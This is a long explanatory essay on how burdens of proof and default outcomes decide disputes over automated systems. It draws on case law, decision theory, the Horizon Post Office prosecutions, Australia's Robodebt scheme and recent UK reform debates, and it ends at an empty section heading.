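# Burden of proof and default outcomes when adjudicators cannot resolve technical disputes

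## What a burden of proof decides when nobody can tell who is right

A burden of proof is a rule about who loses when the adjudicator (whoever must decide the dispute) has heard both sides and still cannot tell which is right. If the adjudicator can form a view of the facts, they act on that view instead. Courts, tribunals, tax offices, benefit agencies and panels that hear complaints against companies all use such rules.

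Disputes about automated systems are prone to end without the adjudicator knowing who is right. For example, an agency's software calculates that someone received too much in benefits, or a bank's model scores an applicant as a bad risk. The affected person seldom sees how the system reached its result, while the operator, which makes or runs the system, usually holds the records. The adjudicator may be a judge or an official with no training in statistics or software, and in some recent research it is an AI model that judges a debate between two other AI systems. The adjudicator must still decide against one side, even without knowing which is right.

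### Why every adjudicator needs a default

A court deciding whether one party owes another money cannot leave the question open as a scientist can, because refusing to order payment is a win for the party that would have paid. So every adjudicator who must rule has a default outcome, whether or not anyone has written it down. The default outcome is the result when the adjudicator cannot tell who is right.

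Lord Hoffmann said in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case in the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, that the law operates "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". If the party with the burden of proof fails to prove a fact, the court treats it as not having happened, whatever the judge suspects. The trial judge had been unable to decide whether the alleged abuse took place. The Lords unanimously refused to accept a "real possibility" of abuse in place of a finding, as the Supreme Court later recalled in *Re S-B (Children)*.

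Judges do not always accept that they cannot tell who is right. *Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter* (1984) reported that the Popi M, a 28-year-old ship, sank in the Mediterranean in near-perfect weather after the plating beside its engine room opened up. The owners claimed on their insurance for a loss by "perils of the seas". The two explanations at trial were a collision with a submarine, which would have favoured the owners, and ordinary wear and tear. According to a summary on Casemine, the trial judge gave seven reasons for thinking a submarine collision extremely improbable but accepted it because he had all but ruled out wear and tear. The House of Lords overturned him in *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)* (1985). Lord Brandon held that the judge had overlooked a third option, finding that the evidence left him in doubt and that the owners, who carried the burden of proof,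 had therefore failed to prove their case.

The consequences of losing can also vary. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal considered several theories about an explosion in a cargo of dangerous goods and accepted that something extraordinary and unexplained must have happened. Scott (2000), in *Control Chemicals v Safbank Line Limited*, considered "absolution from the instance" the appropriate order, which in South African law ends the action without a finding that the defendant was in the right.

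Lord Sumption (2018), giving the UK Supreme Court's judgment in a dispute over damaged cargo, said that courts very rarely decide facts on the burden of proof, because the trial judge can usually find some persuasive evidence, however slight, to break the impasse. This is an experienced judge's impression rather than a count. It may also mean that judges would rather rely on a weak reason than admit they have none, as happened at the trial in *The Popi M*. In a software dispute, the weak reason might be that one expert seemed more confident.

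### Persuasion, production, standard and presumption

"Burden of proof" is a loose phrase, and lawyers use it for rules that do different work.

The most important rule here is the burden of persuasion, under which a named party loses if the adjudicator stays undecided. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) borrows an illustration from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. One person wants an investor to put money into his property, and a rival opposes this. The investor will pay only if he learns that the property is profitable. If he stays unsure, he keeps his money and the rival wins, perhaps without having argued at all. Wigmore called the first person's position the "risk of nonpersuasion".

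In that story the risk falls on the challenger, the party who asks the adjudicator to change how things stand, as it usually does in law. But who counts as the challenger can depend on procedure alone, even when the facts and evidence are identical. An agency is the challenger if it must go to a tribunal to recover an overpayment, whereas the recipient is the challenger if the agency's letter takes effect by itself and the recipient has to appeal.

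The burden of production is a lighter duty to put forward enough evidence for an issue to be considered at all. The US Supreme Court distinguished the two burdens in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), where it read "burden of proof" in a 1946 statute to mean the obligation to persuade, not merely to come forward with evidence. A party who produces nothing loses the issue before anyone weighs it, but producing evidence does not mean the party has persuaded the adjudicator. An operator could meet a burden of production by handing over four hundred pages of model documentation, even if the adjudicator cannot understand any of it.

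The standard of proof sets how convinced the adjudicator must be before the party with the burden wins. The ordinary civil standard is "more likely than not", a probability above 50%. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, supposes 75% (odds of 3 to 1) for the American intermediate standard of "clear and convincing evidence" and 90% or 95% (9 to 1 or 19 to 1) for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kaplow's figures are illustrative, and scholars still argue over whether the standards are probabilities.

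Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, keeps probabilities but replaces the fixed 50% line in the civil standard with a ratio between the probabilities of the competing accounts. When only two answers are possible, the two tests are equivalent, because a probability above 50% is the same as odds better than even. They can give different results when the truth may be something neither side has argued. In *The Popi M*, comparing only the two theories favoured the submarine, but the Lords' answer depended on including "cause unknown" as a third possibility.

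It is tempting to think that the standard of proof already settles who must bring evidence. If the plaintiff needs more than 50%, surely silence means that the plaintiff loses? Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, show why this does not follow. Suppose both parties have an undisputed videotape of the event, and both expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. A defendant whom the tape cleared would play it. If nobody does, the court can infer that the tape shows the defendant at fault, and it can infer this whether the standard is 1% or 99%. (Hay and Spier use "burden of proof" for production alone, so it pays to check which burden a writer means.)

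A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the adjudicator treats as true once a party has shown certain other facts, unless the other side disproves it. American courts presume that a posted letter arrived, that a person missing without explanation for seven years is dead, and that damage to goods in someone's keeping resulted from that person's negligence. Hay and Spier explain some of these presumptions by what is nearly always true and others by which party can get the evidence more easily. Similarly, courts expect a surgeon to answer for an implement left inside a patient, because careful surgeons almost never leave one.

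Some presumptions only require the other side to produce evidence. Once it does, the party relying on the presumption can still lose by default. Others shift the burden of persuasion, and only these change who loses when the adjudicator cannot decide. A reversed burden does this directly by placing the burden of persuasion on the defending party, which in disputes about automated systems is usually the operator.

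### Three ways of being stuck

An adjudicator may be undecided because the evidence is missing, balanced, or too hard for the adjudicator to understand. The same burden of persuasion can settle all three cases, but the reasons for placing it on one side or the other differ in each case.

Evidence was missing in *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), a House of Lords case from Northern Ireland. Thomas Kerr took responsibility for the funeral of a brother he had not seen for some twenty years, and applied for a state payment towards the cost. The regulations ruled him out if another relative with equally close contact was not on a qualifying benefit. Kerr had another brother and a sister somewhere around Belfast, and knew nothing of their finances. The department could have checked its own records using their names and dates of birth, but it never asked him for the dates. The tribunal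 put the burden of proof on Kerr and rejected his claim.

The Lords found for the claimant. Lady Hale thought that a benefits claim should rarely need a burden of proof, because the department investigates claims rather than opposing them. If a fact remains unknown, that should generally count against a side that did not do all it reasonably could to establish it. Where both sides had done all they could, she looked to the wording of the regulations. Uncertainty about a condition of entitlement counts against the claimant, and uncertainty about an exception counts against the department. The rule about relatives was an exception, so the department lost.

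The textbook case of a burden of proof deciding a dispute is equipoise, where the evidence is evenly balanced. The US Department of Labor once applied a "true doubt" rule to benefits claims by miners with black lung disease and by injured harbour workers, under which the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. In *Greenwich Collieries* (O'Connor 1994), the Supreme Court struck the rule down because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 placed the burden of persuasion on the party seeking the order. The rule applied only to exact ties, and Kaplow notes that these have zero probability if the strength of evidence varies continuously, though he allows that the rule for ties may have real effects in practice.

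In the remaining case, all the evidence is available, and it may even point clearly one way to somebody who can read it, but the adjudicator cannot. A benefits reviewer, for example, might have the system's logs, a description of how it matched income records to payments, and two expert reports that contradict each other. Asking for more evidence does not help her and may make things worse. If she calls an expert, she must then choose between experts, and she is no better able to judge the substance than before. Hay and Spier assume that the evidence, once a party presents it, shows the court whether the defendant was negligent. That assumption fails in such a dispute. It may fail more often as AI advocates make long technical arguments easy to produce. Researchers who study debate between AI systems call the extreme case an obfuscated argument, meaning a long argument for a false conclusion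 whose flaw neither side can locate.

Kaplow's main tool, the likelihood ratio, precisely distinguishes evidence that is balanced from evidence the reviewer doesn't understand. The ratio is the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The same file can have a ratio of 10 for an engineer and a ratio of 1 for the reviewer. The reviewer learns only that two confident experts disagree, and they would probably disagree whoever was right.

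A reviewer who finds the evidence balanced has learned that the chances are about even. If she cannot follow the evidence, her best estimate is still whatever it was before she opened the file, which could be 10% or 80%. By its own terms, a rule like "true doubt" does not apply to her, because she cannot tell whether the two sides weigh the same. Lady Hale's approach also gives her little help if both parties have handed over all the evidence they have.

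An ordinary burden of persuasion applies to any adjudicator who stays undecided, including one who cannot resolve a technical dispute. But a legislature that chose it to settle the occasional near-tie may not have considered its effect on a large block of cases, all of which now go against the party that bears the burden. The party that wins by default also has a reason to confuse the adjudicator, which is much easier than manufacturing an exact tie.

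### What each kind of mistake costs

If the evidence favors neither side, the adjudicator can rely only on how often people in this position turn out to be right and how bad it is to be wrong in each direction. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) describes how the stringency of the burden allocates error between wrongly imposing liability and wrongly withholding it. His 2013 article works out where to set the threshold for decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a power plant or approving a drug. The same reasoning applies to a disputed decision about a person.

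Let p be the chance that the affected person is right. Let a be the cost of wrongly rejecting them, and b the cost of wrongly accepting them. Rejecting the person is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × a. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × b. The adjudicator should find for the person when rejecting would cost more:

p × a > (1 − p) × b

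Collecting the terms in p on one side gives p × (a + b) > b, and therefore

p > b / (a + b)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the ordinary civil standard. That standard therefore rests on a judgement about how bad each mistake is, although lawyers seldom present it that way. If wrongly rejecting someone is three times as bad as wrongly accepting them, the threshold drops to a quarter. By the same formula, a 90% standard in a criminal trial makes sense if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

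The right decision can be clear even when the evidence is uninformative. In Kaplow's medical example, the odds are 4 to 1 that a patient does not have a condition, and the test result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves those odds unchanged. If the harm of treating a patient without the condition is a hundredth of the benefit of treating one who has it, the doctor should treat.

In an invented example, an agency's AI system reports that many people received too much benefit, and 1,000 of them dispute it. Each side has an AI advocate, and a human reviewer decides. She can settle 700 cases but cannot follow the arguments in the other 300. Suppose the person is right in 40% of those 300, so 120 owe nothing and 180 owe the money. The reviewer cannot tell which are which, so a single default decides them all. The last three columns give the total harm from the mistakes, counting one wrongly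 excused debt as 1.

| Default in the 300 unresolved cases | People wronged | People wrongly excused | Cost if a/b = 1 | Cost if a/b = 1.5 | Cost if a/b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person must repay | 120 | 0 | 120 | 180 | 240 |
| The agency cancels the debt | 0 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

Making everyone repay costs 120 × a, and cancelling every debt costs 180 × b. The two are equal when a/b is 1.5. The agency should win the cases nobody can decide if the ratio is lower than that, and the affected person should win them if it is higher. The formula b/(a + b) gives the same result. With a at 1.5 and b at 1, the threshold is 0.4, which is the chance that the person is right.

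A ratio of 1.5 is not high. The sum of money is the same whichever way the mistake goes, so any difference between a and b has to come from the mistake's further effects. Someone who repays money they never owed may miss the rent or borrow at a bad rate. Wrongly cancelling a debt costs the public money and may seem unfair to people who did repay. Reasonable people will disagree about the ratio, and the reviewer cannot work it out from the case file, so whoever writes the default has already chosen it for her, perhaps without noticing.

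Drawing lots does not avoid the choice. If the agency cancelled 40% of the disputed debts at random, it would on average wrongly charge 72 people and wrongly excuse 72. That is 144 mistakes, compared with 120 if it made everyone repay. Counted this way, a lottery always averages a number of mistakes between those of the two fixed defaults. Halving every debt could do better, but only if losing half the money does less than half the harm of losing all of it.

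In practice, the 40% would be hard to estimate. The 700 cases that the reviewer could settle are a poor guide because they were the easier ones. The agency could send a random sample of the unresolved files to specialists with time to work through them, but a small sample would give only a rough estimate. If specialists found the person right in 20 of 50 files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, and the ratio at which the better default flips could be anywhere from about 2.8 down to 0.9.

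The calculation also takes the disputes as given. Kaplow warns that the best rule changes once people adjust their conduct to it, because a threshold must then be judged by the harm it deters and the useful activity it discourages. Demougin and Fluet argue in *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* that the common-law standard of proof does not minimise expected error, but may be efficient because it gives people the strongest incentives to behave well.

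Suppose, in the overpayment example, that word gets round that the agency cancels any debt its reviewer cannot understand, and another 100 people who owe the money bring disputes that she cannot follow. Cancelling every unresolved debt would then wrongly excuse 280 people, and the ratio at which that default becomes the better one would rise from 1.5 to about 2.3. If unresolved cases always go the agency's way instead, the agency gains nothing by making its records easier to read, and more people who are right may end up in cases that nobody can decide.

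## The view that the person challenging a system must prove it wrong

In most legal disputes the challenger loses if the adjudicator stays undecided, and many lawyers see no reason to treat software differently. On this view, the record stands until the person who claims that a computer got their case wrong shows that it did.

Richard Whately, an English logician who later became Archbishop of Dublin, defended this view in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He argued that change is not good in itself, so whoever demands a change should give a reason for it. He thought existing arrangements should stand until somebody gives a sufficient reason against them, but he did not claim that they were probably right. Hay, who helped devise the videotape example, has objected to this argument from the status quo.

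There are also practical arguments for this view. A bank with ten million customers receives complaints every day. If any customer could make the bank prove its software correct just by alleging a mistake, people who wanted to delay payment would do so too. The bank would give in to bad claims because fighting them costs more, and its other customers would bear the expense. Requiring some sign of an error first removes most of these claims cheaply. It also lets people rely on a decision once the time for challenging it has passed, which matters as much to a pensioner planning her spending as to the office that pays her.

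Another argument for this view is that a system that has stayed in use is probably right in any given case. A payroll system that got one payslip in five wrong would soon be replaced. English courts reasoned this way about machines long before they dealt with software. In *Nicholas v Penny* (1950) they allowed a speeding conviction to rest on a police car's speedometer, although nobody had shown that it was accurate. In *Tingle Jacobs v Kennedy* (1964) Lord Denning presumed that a set of traffic lights was working properly.

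Defenders of the view can add that the challenger has a much smaller task, needing to show only one fault that matters, while the operator would, strictly speaking, have to rule out every fault. Software engineers have long accepted that testing can find bugs but cannot prove that there are none.

The argument from accuracy has a weak point, because people do not dispute records at random. Suppose a network of 10,000 branches balances its accounts 50 times a year, which makes 500,000 balances. A bug creates a false shortfall in 50 of them, so the software is right 99.99% of the time. In another 150, somebody has taken the money. When a balance shows a shortfall that nobody can explain, the chance that the software caused it is 50 in 200, or 25%. The 99.99% figure is little help in estimating that chance, which depends on how common false shortfalls are compared with real ones. The operator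 may not know this.

In a criminal court, the argument from the status quo instead favours the defendant, who is innocent until convicted. The prosecutor is asking for the change, so by Whately's reasoning the prosecutor should justify everything the conviction depends on, including a computer printout. The case for making defendants disprove computer evidence therefore has to rest on other arguments, chiefly the accuracy of computers and the cost of proving that every machine works.

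### From section 69 to the presumption that computers work

English law once took the opposite approach to computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault did not affect the document's accuracy. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the text.

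In practice, little proof was needed. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the prosecution used till rolls from a Marks & Spencer shop, and a store detective testified that the tills had been working. The House of Lords held that this was enough. The witness had to know what the computer was supposed to do but did not have to be a computer expert. A signed certificate could also be enough.

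In *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings: Hearsay and Related Topics* (1997), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69. It thought the section missed the main sources of error, because most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data, which a certificate that the machine was working would not reveal. Computers were becoming too complex for anyone to certify honestly, and a party holding a printout from somebody else's system might be unable to certify it. The section also applied unevenly, since a prosecutor had to satisfy it to put a printout in evidence, but an expert could base an opinion on the same printout without doing so.

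Parliament repealed section 69 through section 60 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 without replacing it. Since 2000, courts have applied the old presumption about machines to computers. They presume that a computer was operating correctly at the material time unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The Commission recognised the objection that a defendant may know nothing about how the machine works. It answered that the duty to produce evidence is flexible. A court cannot expect more from a party than someone in that position could produce, so very little might be enough from an outsider.

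Critics dispute the basis for the presumption. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* traces it to incorrect conclusions by the Commission, and James Christie, who also made submissions to the ministry, argues in Computer Weekly that the Commission misrepresented the experts it relied on. Whatever its experts said, the Commission divided errors into obvious ones and typing mistakes, which left out the kind that later mattered most, where a system produces a plausible but wrong total from correct entries.

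### How a defendant displaces the presumption

The presumption is rebuttable, and as the Ministry of Justice describes the law, it gives way once someone shows that the software may not have been working correctly. In a criminal trial the steps are these:

1. The prosecutor puts in the printout and calls no evidence about the software. The court treats the computer as having worked.
2. The defendant produces some evidence that it may not have worked. This is a burden of production, so the defendant need not prove that there was a fault.
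3. The judge decides whether that evidence is enough to raise a real issue. If it isn't, the presumption stands and the jury may take the figure as accurate.
4. If it is enough, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was working. Jurors who remain unsure of that cannot rely on the figure.

Formally, then, the burden of persuasion always stays with the prosecutor. But Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords that the presumption has in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

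Her complaint makes sense because the evidence a defendant needs for the second step is in the operator's list of known faults and its records of who changed what. The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires a prosecutor to disclose material that might help the defence. To get a court order for more, though, the defendant must have reasonable cause to believe that the prosecutor holds something disclosable. Someone who has never heard of a fault log cannot easily give a reason for wanting it, and a software supplier that isn't a party to the case may hold the log. So the defendant needs evidence of a fault to get the records that would show one.

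### The Horizon prosecutions

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu built for the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. It could also sue, or bring its own criminal prosecution for theft or false accounting.

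Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, refused to pay a shortfall of about £25,000 and blamed the computer. The Post Office sued him, and he defended himself without a lawyer. In *Post Office v Castleton* (2007), the judge treated the accounts he had signed as binding unless he could show that they were mistaken. Castleton could not show this with the access he had at the branch. The court ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs, and he went bankrupt.

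In 2010 the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress in Surrey, for stealing about £74,000. As the second step requires, she called a computer expert, who raised several ways Horizon might have gone wrong. Her lawyers asked more than once for wider disclosure about the system and failed to get it. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken any money, and asked whether they accepted that Horizon was a tested and reliable system. They convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her expert could describe possible faults but could not identify one at her branch on the relevant days, because the records that might have shown it belonged to Fujitsu.

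Many others never reached a jury. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office charged her with theft, and some defendants accepted deals that stopped them from blaming Horizon. A defendant who expects to lose the argument about the computer has good reason to plead guilty to a lesser charge, so the presumption could affect cases in which no judge applied it.

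The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of reported Horizon convictions at over 900. The Court of Appeal quashed some from 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in a single statute in 2024.

The faults came out in a civil case that about 550 sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser gave judgment on the software in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*. By then the claimants' expert had worked through thousands of Fujitsu's internal records, including the Known Error Log, a database of faults and workarounds that the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. Fraser examined each bug and found that several had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office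 had long denied.

This was the first time a court had seen enough evidence to judge the system, and it required a group action with outside funding. For about two decades, a rule meant to screen out baseless claims had blocked well-founded ones. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of taxpayers' money trying to stop the claimants from proving their case.

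### Was the presumption to blame, or the missing disclosure?

Defenders of the present law reply that the presumption did not convict these people. They argue that the law already required the Post Office to disclose what it knew about faults, and that any defendant who had received that material could have met the second step easily. There is good evidence for this reply. Around the time of Misra's trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff were discussing a bug that had produced wrong balances at dozens of branches, and her defence did not hear of it. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *R v Hamilton* (2021), it relied on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose, which it considered so serious that the prosecutions were an affront to the court's conscience.

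The record of section 69 supports the same conclusion. In a speech published on Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords about a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. Some branches also used an earlier program called Capture in the 1990s, under the same law. In March 2026 Beamish described it as faulty and said that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, according to Parallel Parliament. Section 69 would not have applied where a defendant pleaded guilty. If Parliament had kept the section, the most likely result in the Horizon cases would have been another statement from Fujitsu that the system worked, which its employees were already giving.

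The reply is weaker as a defence of the presumption. Disclosure depends on the prosecutor asking the operator what has gone wrong, and the presumption removes the main reason to ask. A prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked, and who expected the defence to test that proof, would have wanted to see the fault log before the defence did. The failure to disclose in turn made the presumption harder to rebut. In *Hamilton* the Court of Appeal also found that the Post Office had treated a figure from an unreliable system as a certain loss, and had proceeded as if the accused had to prove that there was no loss.

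Better disclosure could still be the more useful reform. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (2024), an article in the *Digital Evidence and Electronic Signature Law Review*, calls for a deterrent against deliberately concealing evidence that the defence may not know exists. Some EU laws go further and tie a failure to disclose to the burden of proof. But disclosure is already under strain. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* reports that the average fraud case involves over 4 million documents, and the government now plans legislation to let police use AI to review them. Among that many documents, a fault log could be overlooked without anyone meaning to hide it.

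### Robodebt

The flaw in Australia's Robodebt scheme was part of its published method, but the people who received the debts still had to disprove them.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. In 2015 the government began comparing the earnings people had reported with the yearly income in their tax records. Where the two did not match, it asked the recipient to explain. If the person did not answer, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the system divided the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

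A person might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight (the rates are invented), the system would calculate that she was overpaid $400 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,200, when she actually owes nothing.

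Section 69 would not have helped her, because the computer was operating as its designers intended. The fault was in inferring a particular fortnight's income from a yearly total. The usual claim about accuracy does not apply either, because averaging is right only for people whose income was steady, and people who move on and off benefits tend not to have steady incomes.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Before Robodebt, officials had often used the department's legal powers to get payslips from employers. The scheme passed that work to the recipients, who had less power to get the records and no reason to have kept them. The department had received internal legal advice in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the legislation.

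Here the argument from the status quo wrongly treated the recipient as the challenger. Under Australian law the government had to prove that a debt existed, but its letters took effect unless the recipient acted. Recipients who did act could win, and in several cases in 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. His reasoning did not bind the department in other cases, and few recipients could have known of it because decisions at that level were not public.

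The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient. In 2021, Justice Murphy approved the settlement of a class action and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected around A$750 million of that. Most recipients had never appealed, and under a rule that makes unchallenged decisions final, their debts would have stood.

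### The call for evidence and the state of reform

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption was still fit for criminal cases, how hard it was to rebut, and what should replace it. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. Text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of what police extracted from a phone would stay under the present rule. This boundary is awkward because a breathalyser also calculates its reading, but without a boundary a prosecutor might have to prove how every phone worked in every case.

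Among those who wanted change, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed a scheme that would move the burden to the prosecution and rank systems in three levels, from rule-based or regulated systems through semi-automated technologies to complex probabilistic AI. The project regards both section 69 and the presumption as outdated, and did not want the section restored. It also warns that reform will fail if the people it is meant to help lack the resources to use it. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, pointed the ministry to detailed submissions by the computer-forensics expert Peter Sommer and by Christie and Alistair Kelman. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reported that the Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, linked the relaxed rule to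 the Post Office convictions.

The main argument against change is the number of cases it would affect. The ministry noted that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow cases down, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. The law firm EMM Legal wrote that this could be the start of one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation, and the title of its article, *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’*, strongly suggests that it opposes the change. The concern about delay is reasonable because phone and camera records appear in a great many trials where nobody doubts them.

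Peers tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. On 11 February 2026 Chakrabarti moved an amendment to bring back section 69, with support from the law-reform charity JUSTICE, which called for admissibility requirements for computer evidence in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). She withdrew the amendment and proposed a different scheme on 10 March, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

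The March version largely addresses the complaint about volume, because undisputed records would need no proof. It leaves open how much a defendant must say before a challenge counts as reasonable. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who supported reform, asked the government in the same debate how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system.

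Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer and another long-standing campaigner, told the House that the minister, Baroness Levitt, had written to him about other countries' rules. According to her letter, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that criminal courts in those countries were still functioning. Levitt preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which are written by a committee of judges and lawyers. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too, and the bill became law without it.

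The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record members discussing the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked. Members approved draft rules on hearsay for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts concern sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 governs business records. Section 129 covers statements by machines that depend on information from a person. It requires proof that the information was accurate, but expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Rules that encourage prosecutors to comply with these sections would make them check what people had typed into a system like Horizon, but a bug that turned correct entries into a wrong total could still go undetected.

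Even that modest change had not arrived by early October 2026. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, do not change the part on hearsay. In September the ministry's web page still listed as forthcoming a summary of the responses to a call for evidence that had closed 17 months earlier. Reform of the civil rule is further off, and a court hearing a case like Castleton's today would still presume that the computer was right. Peers had tried to overturn the presumption for both civil and criminal cases in the Data (Use and Access) Bill, as Parallel Parliament records, and in March Arbuthnot was still asking the government to take up the Civil Procedure Rules.

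## The view that the operator must prove its system right

The opposite rule makes the operator lose whenever the adjudicator stays undecided. Once the affected person says the system got her case wrong, the operator must show that the system got it right. Under this rule, Lee Castleton would have owed nothing unless the Post Office had proved that money was really missing from his branch.

### Why put the burden on the operator?

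The main argument for this view is that the operator holds the evidence. It has the logs, the list of known faults and staff who can interpret both. It also has every other case the system has decided, so it can find out how often the system goes wrong on records like the disputed one, even if nobody has measured this before. An affected person cannot do this because she sees only the letter and the total in her own case.

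The operator also decided what evidence would exist. It chose the software and how long to keep the records, and it may have chosen a method that nobody can rework by hand over one that an official could check. If the affected person carries the burden of proof, every choice that makes the system harder to examine helps the operator in a dispute. Placing the burden on the operator reverses this, so that it loses cases because of those choices.

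Other arguments concern money. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which advised the European Commission, worried that existing law may fail to place losses on the people who benefited from an activity, controlled its risks, or could most cheaply avoid the harm or insure against it. If a lender makes a million automated decisions a year and 200 of them wrongly cost somebody €5,000, compensating all 200 people costs the lender €1 per decision, which it can add to its prices. Without compensation, each of the 200 bears a €5,000 loss alone.

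These arguments about money are weak reasons for reversing the burden. They support making the operator pay for harm its system causes, but they don't help establish whether it caused any. The Expert Group used control and benefit to argue for strict liability, under which the operator of a risky technology, such as robots in public spaces, pays for the harm it causes even if the operator did nothing wrong. It still thought that victims should generally have to prove what caused their harm. A benefits agency also makes no profit from its errors. The case for reversing the burden therefore rests mainly on the operator's control of evidence, and that argument is only as strong as the assumption that the operator has, or should have kept, evidence that would settle the dispute.

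### A pay system that only the employer understood

Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in the same wage group the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. According to the headnote of ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), only the employer knew the criteria. A woman could see what she earned but not which supplements a male colleague received or why. Her union could show only that, among 157 workers, the men earned on average 6.85% more than the women.

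A Danish arbitration board asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (1989) which side bore the burden of proof in a dispute over equal pay. The Court held that the burden moved to an employer with a wholly opaque pay system once a woman showed that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earned less on average than men. According to an English summary published by the Czech Government, the Court reasoned that courts need transparency to tell whether a pay system is free of discrimination, and that without this shift in the burden women would have had no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay.

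Danfoss then had to explain how it had applied each criterion. If "flexibility" meant the quality of someone's work and women systematically received less for it, the Court of Justice concluded that the company must have misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. If it meant willingness to work varying hours or in different places, the company could defend it by showing that this mattered for the employee's particular tasks, and it could defend training in the same way. Seniority needed no special justification, although in *Cadman* (Case C-17/05, 2006) the Court allowed a worker to demand one by raising serious doubts about whether length of service made people better at the job.

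The Court expected the reversal to force employers to make their pay systems transparent. *Danfoss* is harder to apply to disputes about software. A union could gather the pay of 157 people, but an applicant rejected by a bank's model cannot calculate how people like her are treated on average unless the bank or a regulator publishes the figures.

### A tax agency that lost six million people's data

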